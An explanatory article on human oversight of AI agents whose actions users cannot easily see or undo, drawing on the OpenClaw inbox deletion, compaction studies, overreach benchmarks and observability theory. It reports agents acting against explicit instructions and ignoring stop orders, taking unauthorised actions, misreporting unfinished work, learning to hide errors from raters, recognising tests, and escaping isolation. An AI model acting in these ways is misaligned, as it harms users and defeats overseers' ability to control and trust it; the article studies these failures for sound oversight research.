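# Human oversight of AI agents whose actions the user cannot see or undo

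## How an AI agent acts and what its user sees

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a user's goal by choosing and carrying out actions through software tools. An agent with access to a mailbox, a bank account or a folder of files sends the e-mail, makes the payment or deletes the file itself, whereas a chatbot answers with text and leaves the user to decide what to do with it. Human oversight of agents covers how people learn what an agent is doing, stop it, and correct what it has done. Oversight is hard when the user sees few of the agent's actions and cannot undo some of them.

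A small incident in February 2026 showed the difficulty of overseeing an agent. Summer Yue, who directs work at Meta on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), was using an open-source agent called OpenClaw to tidy her e-mail. The agent ran on a Mac mini (Tom's Hardware, *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*). Yue told it to look through one more inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started clearing the inbox anyway. Her posts and screenshot of the chat, reproduced in Willison (2026), show that she asked the agent what it was doing at 6:00 pm. Over the next three minutes she sent three increasingly blunt orders to stop, while the agent went on issuing commands. A comment in one command described a "nuclear option" that would trash everything older than 15 February except a list of messages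 to keep. She could not stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed its processes.

Yue called it a "rookie mistake", according to Ahmed's (2026) Fortune article, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*. She had first tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox, where it caused no problems, and then ran it on her real one. Readers also told her that OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a plain "stop" message. If they were right, her messages may have failed because none contained only that word, a requirement that a user in a hurry could easily forget.

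The size of the loss is uncertain. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 publicly reported incidents, puts it at more than 200 e-mails "irreversibly deleted". But the visible command referred to trashing messages, and mail services commonly let people recover them for a while, so some of the loss may have been temporary.

### The loop of model and harness

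The language model in an agent produces text. The software around the model, called the harness, acts on that text. It runs the model's actions, asks for permissions and keeps records. OpenClaw and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, are both harnesses (*SkVM*, 2026). The same model can run in many different harnesses.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop that runs OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The harness builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request to outside software, such as "list the files in this folder" or "send this e-mail". If it returns a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The loop ends when the model returns a message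 with no tool call. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and the closing message may be as short as "I added the architecture.md you asked for". The sequence of tool calls between the user's request and the closing message is the action chain.

An e-mail is deleted only if the harness runs the deletion. The harness is therefore the natural place for a firm limit, because it can refuse a call whatever the model outputs. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) includes such control in its definition. A harness must have a loop, tools, prompt management and at least one control mechanism that does not depend on the model following instructions. Yue's instruction was only a sentence in the prompt, so it relied on the model to follow it, and the harness evidently ran the deletions without checking whether she had approved them. Hard limits can also have gaps. Codex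 confines its own command-line tool to a sandbox, which restricts access to files and the network, but external tools that the user connects must provide their own safeguards.

Yue blamed the loss of her instruction on a step called compaction. The prompt grows with every tool result, but a model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the window is nearly full, the harness replaces the history with a shorter summary, and the agent continues from that. Yue wrote that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that the summary left out her instruction to wait.

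That is her own diagnosis, but an experiment makes it plausible. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a similar task to an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. The agent could list, read and delete e-mails, and was instructed to suggest deletions but not to act until told. In 100 sessions it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards the researchers sent a message such as "continue", which authorised no deletion, and the agent deleted e-mails in 30 of the 100 sessions. The summary had lost the instruction in 75 sessions, including 28 of the 30 with deletions. When the researchers repeated the instruction right after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell to 13. The loss of the instruction therefore explains much of the behaviour, though the agent sometimes deleted e-mails even when it still had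 the instruction.

The models in that study were mostly small or open ones. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested several leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on long programming tasks. In one set of tasks, the prompt contained three rules against cheating, and the first summary dropped about one of them on average. In recorded sessions with real users, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Salle and colleagues' explanation is that the agent's progress is saved in files it can reread, while a prohibition may exist only in the conversation.

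The user may not notice this failure, because the agent keeps working competently after losing the prohibition and the screen may look the same. Wang, Zhang and colleagues built a component that stores such instructions separately and adds them back after each compaction, and more than 90% of them survived. OpenClaw has a memory file that serves a similar purpose, and the agent wrote Yue's rule into it after the incident. Both remedies are partial, because they keep the rule in the model's context but don't make the harness refuse a deletion.

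### A month of invoices

Suppose the manager of a small firm tells an agent to "settle this month's supplier invoices and let the suppliers know". The firm's mailbox holds thirty invoices, and each takes six tool calls, so the action chain contains 180 calls if none has to be repeated.

| Tool call | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Find the e-mail with the invoice | Nothing |
| Read the attached invoice | Nothing |
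| Match the invoice to an order | Nothing |
| Enter the invoice in the ledger | The firm's own records |
| Pay the supplier | The bank balances of the firm and the supplier |
| Write to the supplier | What the supplier knows and expects |

Payments and letters have external effects, meaning changes outside the systems that the user controls. The manager can correct the ledger on her own, but she needs help from the supplier or a bank to recover a payment, and no one can take back an e-mail that a supplier has already read.

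The manager normally sees only the request she typed, perhaps some prompts asking for permission, and a closing message such as "I paid 30 invoices and told the suppliers". Some harnesses also show the work on screen as it happens, but few people who delegate a job want to watch all 180 steps. Between the request and the closing message, the agent made choices without asking her. Two invoices looked alike, and it treated one as a duplicate. A supplier's invoice gave a different account number from the ledger, and it paid the account on the invoice. It may also have accepted a supplier's new payment terms while writing to them. Accepting those terms would be overreach, an action beyond what the user authorised, whether or not it does harm. The closing message could be accurate without mentioning any of these choices.

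### Oversight and control

By 6:01 pm Yue could see that the agent was doing what she had forbidden, but she could not stop it until she reached the Mac mini. She had some oversight of the agent but, until then, no control over it. Oversight means following and judging what a system does to catch mistakes and get them corrected, while control means the power to start, limit or halt its actions. Either can exist without the other. A payment limit at the bank controls the agent even when nobody is watching, and a manager who reads last month's bank statement oversees payments she can no longer prevent.

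Regulators and standards bodies often fail to distinguish clearly between "control" and "oversight", and Manheim and Homewood (2025) try to separate them in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*. They define control as operational, happening before or during a system's operation. Oversight happens afterwards or at the level of management and policy, and "supervision" covers both. They add that oversight meant to prevent harm ultimately needs control. An alert about an odd payment, for example, helps only if somebody can hold the payment. In everyday usage, an approval prompt counts as human oversight, although a prompt that lets the user block the action would be control on their definition. This looser usage is harmless as long as one checks, for each safeguard, whether the person can see the action in time and whether she can stop it.

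In this broad sense, oversight can take place before, during and after a run, a division that Manheim and Homewood adapt from work on autonomous weapons. Before the run, the manager decides which tools the agent gets, which account it can pay from and how much it can spend. During the run, she can watch the agent, approve or refuse individual actions, and interrupt it. After the run, she can compare the bank statement with the ledger, read the agent's records and ask a supplier for a refund. These stages overlap more for agents than for weapons, since an agent may work all day and the manager may be reviewing the morning's payments while the afternoon's are going out.

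Oversight during a run works only if people have time to intervene. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found 60 incidents in which people could see a failure but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect. In 54 of them, the agent took the lead and the user only delegated, approved or watched. These incidents all reached the press or a public database, so they cannot be used to estimate how common such failures are.

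### How closely people supervise agents today

The companies that run the models have the best view of ordinary use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) drew on two sources. The first was the company's public API, through which thousands of customers connect their own software to its Claude models. The API data covers varied uses, but the researchers could not reliably join separate requests into sessions, so they studied single tool calls. The second source was Claude Code, where they could follow whole sessions, but only in one product and almost entirely for programming.

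The researchers drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the API and had Claude label each one from its context. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Claude judged 0.8% of the actions irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, though irreversibility is less simple than the label suggests.

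The 73% is an upper bound because Claude's labels sometimes counted a human as involved when none was. For example, a transcript may include a person's message only because the agent is sorting it. When the researchers checked the labels by hand, they found this error, but Claude was nearly always right when it said no human was involved. Humans were involved in 67% of calls for complex goals, which have the most steps to check, and 87% for the simplest.

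The 0.8% figure is reassuring about a typical tool call, but it still amounts to about 8,000 actions in the sample. It is also a share of calls, while users hand over whole tasks. If every run made 125 calls and ended with one irreversible payment, the share would still be 0.8%, even though every run included an irreversible action. Nearly half of the sampled calls were software engineering, where an agent may edit the same files repeatedly, and sampling by call gives such long runs extra weight. In the invoice example, 60 of the 180 calls pay or write to somebody outside the firm.

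Claude Code users supervise the agent differently as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking, in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is the work it does between starting and stopping), compared with about 9% for more experienced users. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

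That is probably partly true, but people interrupt for many reasons. In 32% of cases they did so to supply missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The interruption rate also leaves out turns that users should have interrupted but did not. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and the people who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. Watching also gets harder as runs get longer. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

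The study covers one provider over a few months, and people may use other companies' agents differently. A model assigned the labels, and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. They could not always tell real actions from simulated ones, so some of the alarming cases, such as apparent data thefts, were probably security tests. Customers may also have had people review an agent's work later, which the API traffic would not show. The most serious limitation for oversight is that the API data consist of isolated calls. An e-mail to a supplier looks harmless by itself, even if the agent paid the wrong account in the previous call.

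## Why judging the result is not enough

The most familiar way to supervise an AI system is oversight by evaluation, which means judging its results, either each result before use or a sample of results before deployment. The manager in the invoice example could read the agent's closing message and look over the ledger every month before relying on either. Or she could first try the agent on a batch of old invoices, with no real money involved, and let it work alone if it handled enough of them correctly.

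Evaluation suits a chatbot well. A draft letter has no effect until somebody sends it, and a careful reader can find its faults on the page. With an agent that pays suppliers and writes to them, evaluation works only if four premises hold:

1. The result shows what matters about how the agent reached it.
2. The judge can tell a good result from a bad one.
3. Nothing takes effect before the judgement.
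4. The cases tested resemble the cases that come later.

A manager who relies on tests depends heavily on the last premise, because she is predicting from a sample and nobody checks the real payments before they go out. She wouldn't need the premise if she checked every result.

### Overreach behind a correct result

Suppose the agent has paid all thirty invoices and the ledger matches the bank statement. The agent may have done exactly what the manager wanted, but it may also have opened the payroll folder to find out who approves large payments, or promised a supplier faster payment in future. The ledger and the statement would look the same either way.

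Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often agents take actions the user has not authorised. They built AuthorizationBench, a benchmark of 286 tasks, from 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions. Each task has a user instruction, a definition of what counts as completing it, and one or more specific actions that the user has not authorised. The agents worked in a simulated environment where the unauthorised actions were possible but never necessary, and they could ask a simulated user questions. Four models, each at low and high reasoning effort (roughly, how much the model works through before it acts), ran every task in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs.

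The agents overreached in 19.2% of the runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness. Of the 6,327 runs that completed the task, 1,209 (19.1%) contained overreach, so completion did not indicate whether the agent had stayed within its instructions. In one task, the user asked an agent to diagnose a programming error and let it consult a forum. The agent found the right fix, but a user who checked only the fix would have missed that the agent also posted sensitive code to the forum from the user's account.

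Looking for damage would also have missed some of this overreach, because more than a third of it came in tasks where the unauthorised action did no direct harm to safety or privacy. More reasoning effort made no overall difference. Agents overreached in 19.3% of runs at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing the task overreached in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The gap remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, harness, effort and subject area. But they did not randomly assign which agents asked. Agents may ask more often in tasks where the limits of their authority are easy to notice, so the figures don't prove that asking prevents overreach.

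The 19.2% figure is not an estimate for everyday use, because the tasks derive from known failures and each puts some pressure on the agent to overstep. On the other hand, the researchers counted only the unauthorised actions they had listed in advance, and they limited the tasks to five minutes.

An agent can overreach just by reading data, which is especially hard to see in the result because it changes nothing. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built 648 tasks that each contained a tempting shortcut. For example, an agent drafting a follow-up e-mail already had the contact record it needed, but could also search a manager's mailbox for extra detail. Collecting too much data early in the run was the most common kind of overreach. The models that completed at least 90% of the tasks overreached in 43% to 61% of their runs, while the weakest models overreached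 least, partly because they got little done. The shortcuts were rarely necessary, since 86.18% of the tasks had at least one run that succeeded without overreach.

Those rates are high by design, because the researchers kept only tasks that had already led trial models to overreach. Zhang and colleagues found no link between ability and overreach, but three of their four models completed about 95% of the tasks, so there was little difference in ability to compare. Neither study gives a reason to expect that better models will overreach less.

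A test that checks only the final result can miss rules the agent broke on the way there. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, re-examined runs from a widely used test of customer-service agents, which counts a run as a success if it ends in the right state. Between 27% and 78% of the successes, depending on the model and the type of service, involved some violation, such as breaking company policy or misstating it to the customer. These figures rely on another model's judgment of the violations, and the agents used models that newer ones have since surpassed. The researchers also found flaws in the benchmark itself.

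The agent may not mention anything unusual in its closing message to the manager. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service, and to report how they had scoped the review. Each set was small enough for the model to take in all of it, but in 67.9% of 1,140 runs the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, the agent misled the user by claiming full coverage or failing to disclose the gap. The agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

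Agents' reports on real work are also unreliable. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from programmers' sessions against the records of what the agents had done. At least one claim in 37.24% of the reports was contradicted or not supported by the records. In a separate set of claims that agents withdrew after users challenged them, the most common fault by far was overstating success.

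### Defects in plain sight

Even a manager who can see the whole result may not notice what is wrong with it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people who each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. For each task, the agent wrote a Python function, which participants could read, run on their own inputs, edit and ask the agent about before handing it in. In two of each person's tasks, the code contained a silent defect, meaning that it broke one of the requirements but passed the task's automatic checks. The researchers had warned everyone that these checks covered only basic functionality.

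The participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. They missed it in the other 43, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence in the code 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was nearly the same whether they caught the defect or missed it (4.30 against 4.12 in the first half of the session, and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second). The manager's sense that the work looks right is therefore poor evidence of its correctness.

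Participants did some checking beyond the compulsory minimum in 65 of the 71 tasks, so carelessness doesn't explain these misses. But often they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code, and neither was likely to reveal the defect. In 35 tasks they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they misread the evidence.

In one task, similar to the invoice example, the agent had to total a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not have revealed the error. A test with one charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should be zero. If the manager's agent overlooks suppliers' credit notes, the ledger can still add up, and she will find the mistake only if she thinks of credit notes herself.

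People catch some defects far more often than others. The participants solved the refund problem 75% of the time, but the hardest one only 8% of the time. They also improved with practice, from 27.8% in the first round to 51.4% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. Users of real agents rarely get such feedback about the silent defects they have accepted.

An obvious failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They caught half of the silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second result comes from just six people, so it is only suggestive. The experiment used short tasks and planted defects, and some participants said they tried less hard because the stakes felt low. A manager with real money at risk might try harder, but she would also have much more to check than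 a single function.

She could ask another AI model to judge the result, but *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that models tend to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent finished the task. Yang and colleagues got better results from a detector that also examines how the agent worked, comparing each claim in its report with the record of the run. The detector scored 93.06% on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, about 13 points more than a model that had the same records but was simply asked to find unfaithful claims.

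### What agents learn from partial judgements

A judge's blind spots can do further damage if developers train the agent on her verdicts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people pick which of two outputs or runs they prefer, and training makes the agent more likely to behave in the preferred way. In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Lang, Foote and colleagues worked out mathematically what happens when those people see only part of each run.

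In their main example, an agent has to install a driver and then a program that needs it. The person rating the agent sees only a log. If the program fails to install, the agent can either let the error appear in the log or suppress it. When the log shows the driver and nothing else, the rater can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried to install the program. Suppose she thinks these two explanations are equally likely. With a small penalty for hiding an error, the formulas of Lang and colleagues give these values:

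| What happened | True value | Value in the rater's eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Driver and program both installed | 11 | 11 |
| Program failed, error in the log | −4 | −4 |
| Program failed, agent hid the error | −5 | −2 |
| Driver installed, program not attempted | 1 | −2 |

The rater's −2 is the average of −5 and 1. If the installation succeeds half the time, an agent that logs its errors gets an average reward of (11 − 4) / 2 = 3.5, and the rater also values it at 3.5. An agent that hides errors gets a true average reward of (11 − 5) / 2 = 3.0, but the rater values it at (11 − 2) / 2 = 4.5. Training on her ratings therefore favours the agent that hides errors, although it is worse by her own standards.

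More suspicion would help, but only if the rater put the chance of a hidden failure above five in six whenever the log showed nothing about the installation. But she would then also give very low ratings to an agent that had sensibly decided not to attempt it.

A run's true value can differ from its apparent value, which is the average true value of all the runs that would have looked the same to the rater, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Training on her choices maximises the apparent value. Lang and colleagues proved that if the resulting behaviour isn't truly the best, and the best behaviour would not have earned the highest ratings, the trained agent must have at least one of two faults. In the first, which they call deceptive inflation, the agent gets higher ratings than the best agent would, and the rater overestimates it more. In the second, overjustification, the agent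 gives up real value so that the rater underestimates it less. An agent does this when it fills its log with unwanted details to prove that it did the work.

The theorem assumes that each run always looks the same to the rater and that training finds the behaviour with the highest ratings. It also treats her beliefs as fixed. If she knew exactly how the agent behaved, and reasoned perfectly from that, she would allow for the hidden errors and the problem would disappear. Lang and colleagues confirmed the example in a small simulation with an artificial rater, where the agent learned to hide errors. They also tried giving the learning algorithm information about what the rater could see. This produced the best behaviour in three of four test cases, but not in the example above, because the rater's choices did not contain enough information to determine how bad a hidden error was.

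The theory shows that an incentive exists, but not how strongly it affects current agents. Smyth and colleagues found misleading reviews of the kind one would expect from agents trained to look successful, but the reviews could have other causes.

### Mistakes before the verdict

By the time the manager reads "I paid 30 invoices", the money has gone. She can stop using the agent or ask a supplier for a refund, but she can no longer stop the payments. How much this matters depends on how likely the agent is to make a mistake during a long run.

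If each step in a 50-step chain is correct 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all 50 are correct is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%, so 39.5% of such chains contain at least one error. Watching the start of the run hardly helps. If the manager sees five correct steps, the chance of an error in the remaining 45 is still 1 − 0.99⁴⁵, or 36.4%. At the same reliability, the 180 calls of the invoice run would contain at least one error 83.6% of the time. To bring that below 5%, each call would have to be correct about 99.97% of the time. Many errors are harmless, such as a search that the agent has to repeat.

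Real errors are seldom independent. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes independence as a useful starting assumption that experiments have not confirmed. Runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong. What this does to the arithmetic depends on what the 99% refers to:

- **An average over all steps in all runs.** If errors cluster, fewer runs contain any, but the bad runs contain many. In the extreme case, one run in a hundred is wrong at every step and the others are flawless. Only 1% of chains then contain an error, and five correct steps are enough to show that a run is sound.
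- **The chance that the next step is correct when all earlier ones were.** The figures of 39.5% and 36.4% then stand, whatever happens after the first error. If one error leads to others, the affected runs just end up worse.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes agents that repeat their earlier mistakes until the whole run fails. The researchers roughly estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures on three sets of agent tasks resembled this pattern, though the classification was partly subjective and the models are no longer current. In the invoice run, an agent that wrongly treats two similar invoices as duplicates may go on to skip every later pair that looks alike. A manager who spot-checks a few ordinary invoices would see nothing wrong.

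Agents can also correct their errors later. If an agent noticed and repaired four out of five errors, each step would leave a lasting error only 0.2% of the time, and the share of 50-step chains with a lasting error would fall from 39.5% to 9.5%. But the agent has to notice the error first. *ASIWorld* (2026) tested agents in a simulated survival world. Most eventually recovered when they received an explicit error, but they did worse at remembering details and preparing ahead when nothing prompted them. An agent that pays the wrong account gets no error message, because the bank just confirms the payment.

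*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced where errors began in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run. In the invoice example, that is during the sixth invoice, with 24 suppliers still to pay. In 72% of the failed runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. The study covered only failures, so it can't show how often agents recover, and an AI model did the annotation. Still, the failures suggest that checking halfway through could be much more useful than checking at the end, as long as somebody looks at the right evidence.

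### Tests that differ from the real work

If the manager can't judge the payments in time, she may rely on testing the agent beforehand. Summer Yue's test inbox misled her about how OpenClaw would treat her real one, and a test on last year's invoices could mislead the manager too. The test might include no supplier who had changed bank accounts, no fraudulent invoice and no credit note, or it might be too short for the agent to lose any instructions.

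Detecting rare failures reliably also takes a great many test runs. An agent that fails in 3% of runs would still pass 100 test runs in a row about 5% of the time. So even if the real work is exactly like the tests, a perfect score over 100 runs does not quite rule out a failure rate of 3%.

The model may also recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) points out that behaviour under test may not be informative about behaviour in ordinary use if models respond to signs that they are being evaluated. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to sort 746 transcripts into tests and real use. When a randomly chosen test was compared with a randomly chosen real conversation, the models' scores ranked the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In each family of closed models, the newest was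 the best at this. Part of the models' success may come from the mix of transcripts, since short question-and-answer exchanges were common among the tests and coding sessions were common among the real conversations.

Li and colleagues measured whether models recognise a test, not whether recognising it changes their behaviour. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, and another in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. A model might behave better in a test because it is being observed, or worse because it infers that a simulated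 payment has no consequences. The manager would have trouble telling which of these, if either, had affected her test.

### Coding agents in sandboxes

Programmers could fairly object that they already oversee agents by their results, and that this works. The 2025 Understanding AI article *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* makes this case well. Some coding agents run in a sandbox on a separate virtual machine in the cloud. The agent can't affect anything outside the sandbox, so the user doesn't have to approve each action. When the agent finishes, she looks at the code and deletes that copy of the agent if she dislikes the result. Code she accepts can then go through automated tests and a review by an experienced developer. The company can release the code to 1% of its users first, and it can reverse a harmful change because its version-control system keeps every earlier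 state of the code.

Data from real coding sessions support the objection to some extent. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what the agent had done. In 90.50% of them, the harm was wasted effort or lost trust, with no irreversible damage. But this figure leaves out problems that developers didn't notice or didn't complain about. The model that graded severity also matched the human reference in only 64% of a sample. Many of these agents probably worked directly in developers' own projects, so version control may have done as much as sandboxes to keep the damage reversible.

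The objection is right about coding, because a sandbox withholds the effects of the agent's work until somebody accepts the result. The premise that nothing takes effect before the judgement is therefore true again. A sandbox also makes overreach easier to see, since the reviewer can compare the files before and after and knows that nothing else has changed. But it does not make the reviewer a better judge. Dissanayake and colleagues planted silent defects in code, and people who checked the code accepted most of them.

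The sandbox also has to be closed. The agent that posted sensitive code to a forum was working on a programming task too, but it could reach other people. Smyth and colleagues mention a more serious incident in which agents that were supposed to run in isolation hacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A user therefore can't assume an agent has had no outside effects just because someone meant to confine it.

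Understanding AI extends the argument beyond software. Organisations already split important decisions, such as building a factory, into proposal, review and execution, and an agent could prepare the proposal. Much of the invoice run could work this way if the harness held back payments and letters until the manager had checked them (a technique called staging). But some steps have to happen before the proposal is finished. If an invoice and the ledger show different account numbers, the agent may have to e-mail the supplier to ask which is right, and that e-mail takes effect before the manager has any result to judge.

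## What it means to observe an agent's actions

A manager who can't wait for the result has to follow what the agent does along the way. The agent's observability is how well she can do this. The term comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes, where a system is observable if someone can infer its internal state from its outputs.

The state of a car moving along a straight road at constant speed consists of its position and its speed. Anyone who sees its position at two moments can calculate the speed. But someone who sees only the speedometer can never work out where the car is, because the readings would be the same anywhere on the road.

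Simple (linear) systems have an exact test for observability. The state is a list x of n numbers, the state one moment later is Ax, and the output is Cx, where A and C are matrices. The system is observable exactly when C, CA, CA², ..., CAⁿ⁻¹ together have n linearly independent rows. For the car, n is 2. Seeing the position gives the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are independent. Seeing only the speed gives (0, 1) twice, so the position stays hidden. The rater in Lang and colleagues' example had the same problem, because her log looked the same whether the agent had hidden a failure or never tried to install the program.

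The control theory definition needs some changes for a person supervising an agent. It assumes an observer who never misses a reading and calculates perfectly, but the manager gets tired and has other work. She also needs to know only what the agent has done and what it is about to do, not its whole internal state, which would include billions of numbers inside the model. An agent's observability is therefore the degree to which a person can tell from what she sees, in time to act, what the agent has done and is about to do. It depends on the person as well as the software.

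### From the record to the person

In the invoice run, the agent found a different account number on one invoice and paid that account. The manager could have observed this only if four conditions held:

| Condition | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The harness records the step | The log contains "payment made" but no account number |
| The interface shows her the step | The number sits in a file she never opens |
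| She understands it | She reads the number without realising that the ledger has another |
| She understands it in time | She spots the mismatch after the bank has sent the money |

A live screen can show the manager a step that isn't recorded, but only if she is watching when it happens. She depends on the record for everything she doesn't see live.

Understanding is the hardest condition to check from outside. In the experiment with silent defects in code, Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time went on the repair. But the successful participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% against 43%), probably because they were reading and thinking. Their rates of typing and mouse movement were no different, so a harness that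 measured oversight by counting clicks would not have detected this difference.

Knowledge mattered too. The six beginners in Python fixed 17% of the defects, and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%. These groups are small, but it makes sense that the same code on the same screen was more observable to some people than to others.

Whether the manager understands a step in time depends partly on whether she is watching. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work, 12 of them at Microsoft. The developers rarely monitored an agent as it ran. Instead, they set limits beforehand, agreed on a plan with the agent, and reviewed the code afterwards. Some noticed indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent midway was unreliable, and one developer described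 having to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when these developers mostly gave agents small tasks. Waiting until the end made sense for them because they could still reject the code, but it would be too late for the manager's payments.

### Calls, arguments, effects and reasons

If the manager does watch, the screen can show her several different things about each step:

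- **The call:** which tool the agent used, such as "make a payment".
- **The arguments:** the details it passed to the tool, such as the amount and the account number.
- **The effect:** what changed as a result.
- **The stated reason:** what the agent wrote about why it took the step.

A user learns little from seeing which tool the agent called, since a correct payment and a fraudulent one use the same tool. The arguments are more useful, but they show only what the agent requested, which may differ from what happened. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a test of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent operates a web browser. One participant was ordering a pizza and added garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the cart, but the cart in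 the browser held only two.

To show an effect reliably, a harness has to check the outside system after the call, for example by reading the cart again or fetching the bank's confirmation. But no software can show the manager effects such as what a supplier concluded from an e-mail.

An agent's assumptions are also easy to miss, because they aren't tool calls. The same participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 answers were wrong. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

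Watching an agent can narrow what a person notices. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 mock web tasks, each with one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked box that shares the user's data. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone. For the other eight, they watched a recording of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, and could reject its actions.

Supervision helped overall. The avoidance rate was higher with a supervised agent than for people alone in ten tasks, equal in four and lower in two. The paper counts the four ties as improvements. The rate rose from 33% to 80% for pre-ticked boxes. However, Operator was the most cautious of the six agents the researchers had tried, and participants often avoided a trap without recognising it because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected.

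They were slightly less aware of the manipulation when supervising, and reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of the supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. Several said they had looked only at the product the agent selected and ignored the rest of the page. The difference and the study were both small, but it is plausible that a supervisor who follows the agent's path notices less because they see few of the alternatives it passed over. Supervised runs avoided unnecessary account registration only 25% of the time, compared with 40% for people working alone.

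### Observing and explaining

Observability is different from explainability, which is how well a person can understand why a model produced a particular output. A bank statement shows that a payment was made but not why. An agent can also give a convincing explanation for a payment that never went through.

A case from a computational biology laboratory shows how much a person can learn without an explanation. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 primer from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh describe their fieldwork with scientists who test agents on ordinary laboratory tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated averages for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer passed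 the test.

The scientists found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. They could reject the method without knowing why the model had chosen it. Explanations matter more for predicting what an agent will do next. If the manager knew why the agent trusted the account number on the invoice over the one in the ledger, she could better predict whether it would do so again.

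### A raw trace of 300 calls

Even if the harness gives the manager a complete trace of a run with 300 calls, including every argument and result, she still has to read it.

Passi and Singh cite a run in which a team of five agents answered a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, or about 80 words each. At that length, 300 entries would come to about 24,000 words. Someone who reads 240 words a minute would need 100 minutes to read them without checking anything.

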